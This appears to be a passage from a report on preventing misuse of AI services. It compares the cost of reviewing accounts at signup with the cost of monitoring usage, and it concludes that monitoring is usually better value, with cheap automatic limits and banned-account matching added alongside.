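Suppose each flagged account costs $20 to review. In the million-account example, reviewing all 3,570 signup flags would cost $71,400 and find at most 70 misusers, or about $1,020 per misuser. If 1 in 10 monitoring flags correctly identifies a misuser, finding one through monitoring costs $200. By this rough estimate, monitoring is better value unless more than about 80% of the harm happens before the company notices.

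A phishing site, or a person who needs only one dangerous answer, might well do that much of their harm in a day. The Malian surveillance system probably took much longer to build. The calculation also overestimates how well a signup screen would work, because it assumes that staff could recognise every misuser from a phone number, a payment card and a few other details.

Manual reviews and identity checks at signup compete with monitoring for money, and monitoring will often take priority. Automatic usage limits and searches for new accounts that match banned ones cost very little to run, so a company can afford both without cutting its monitoring.
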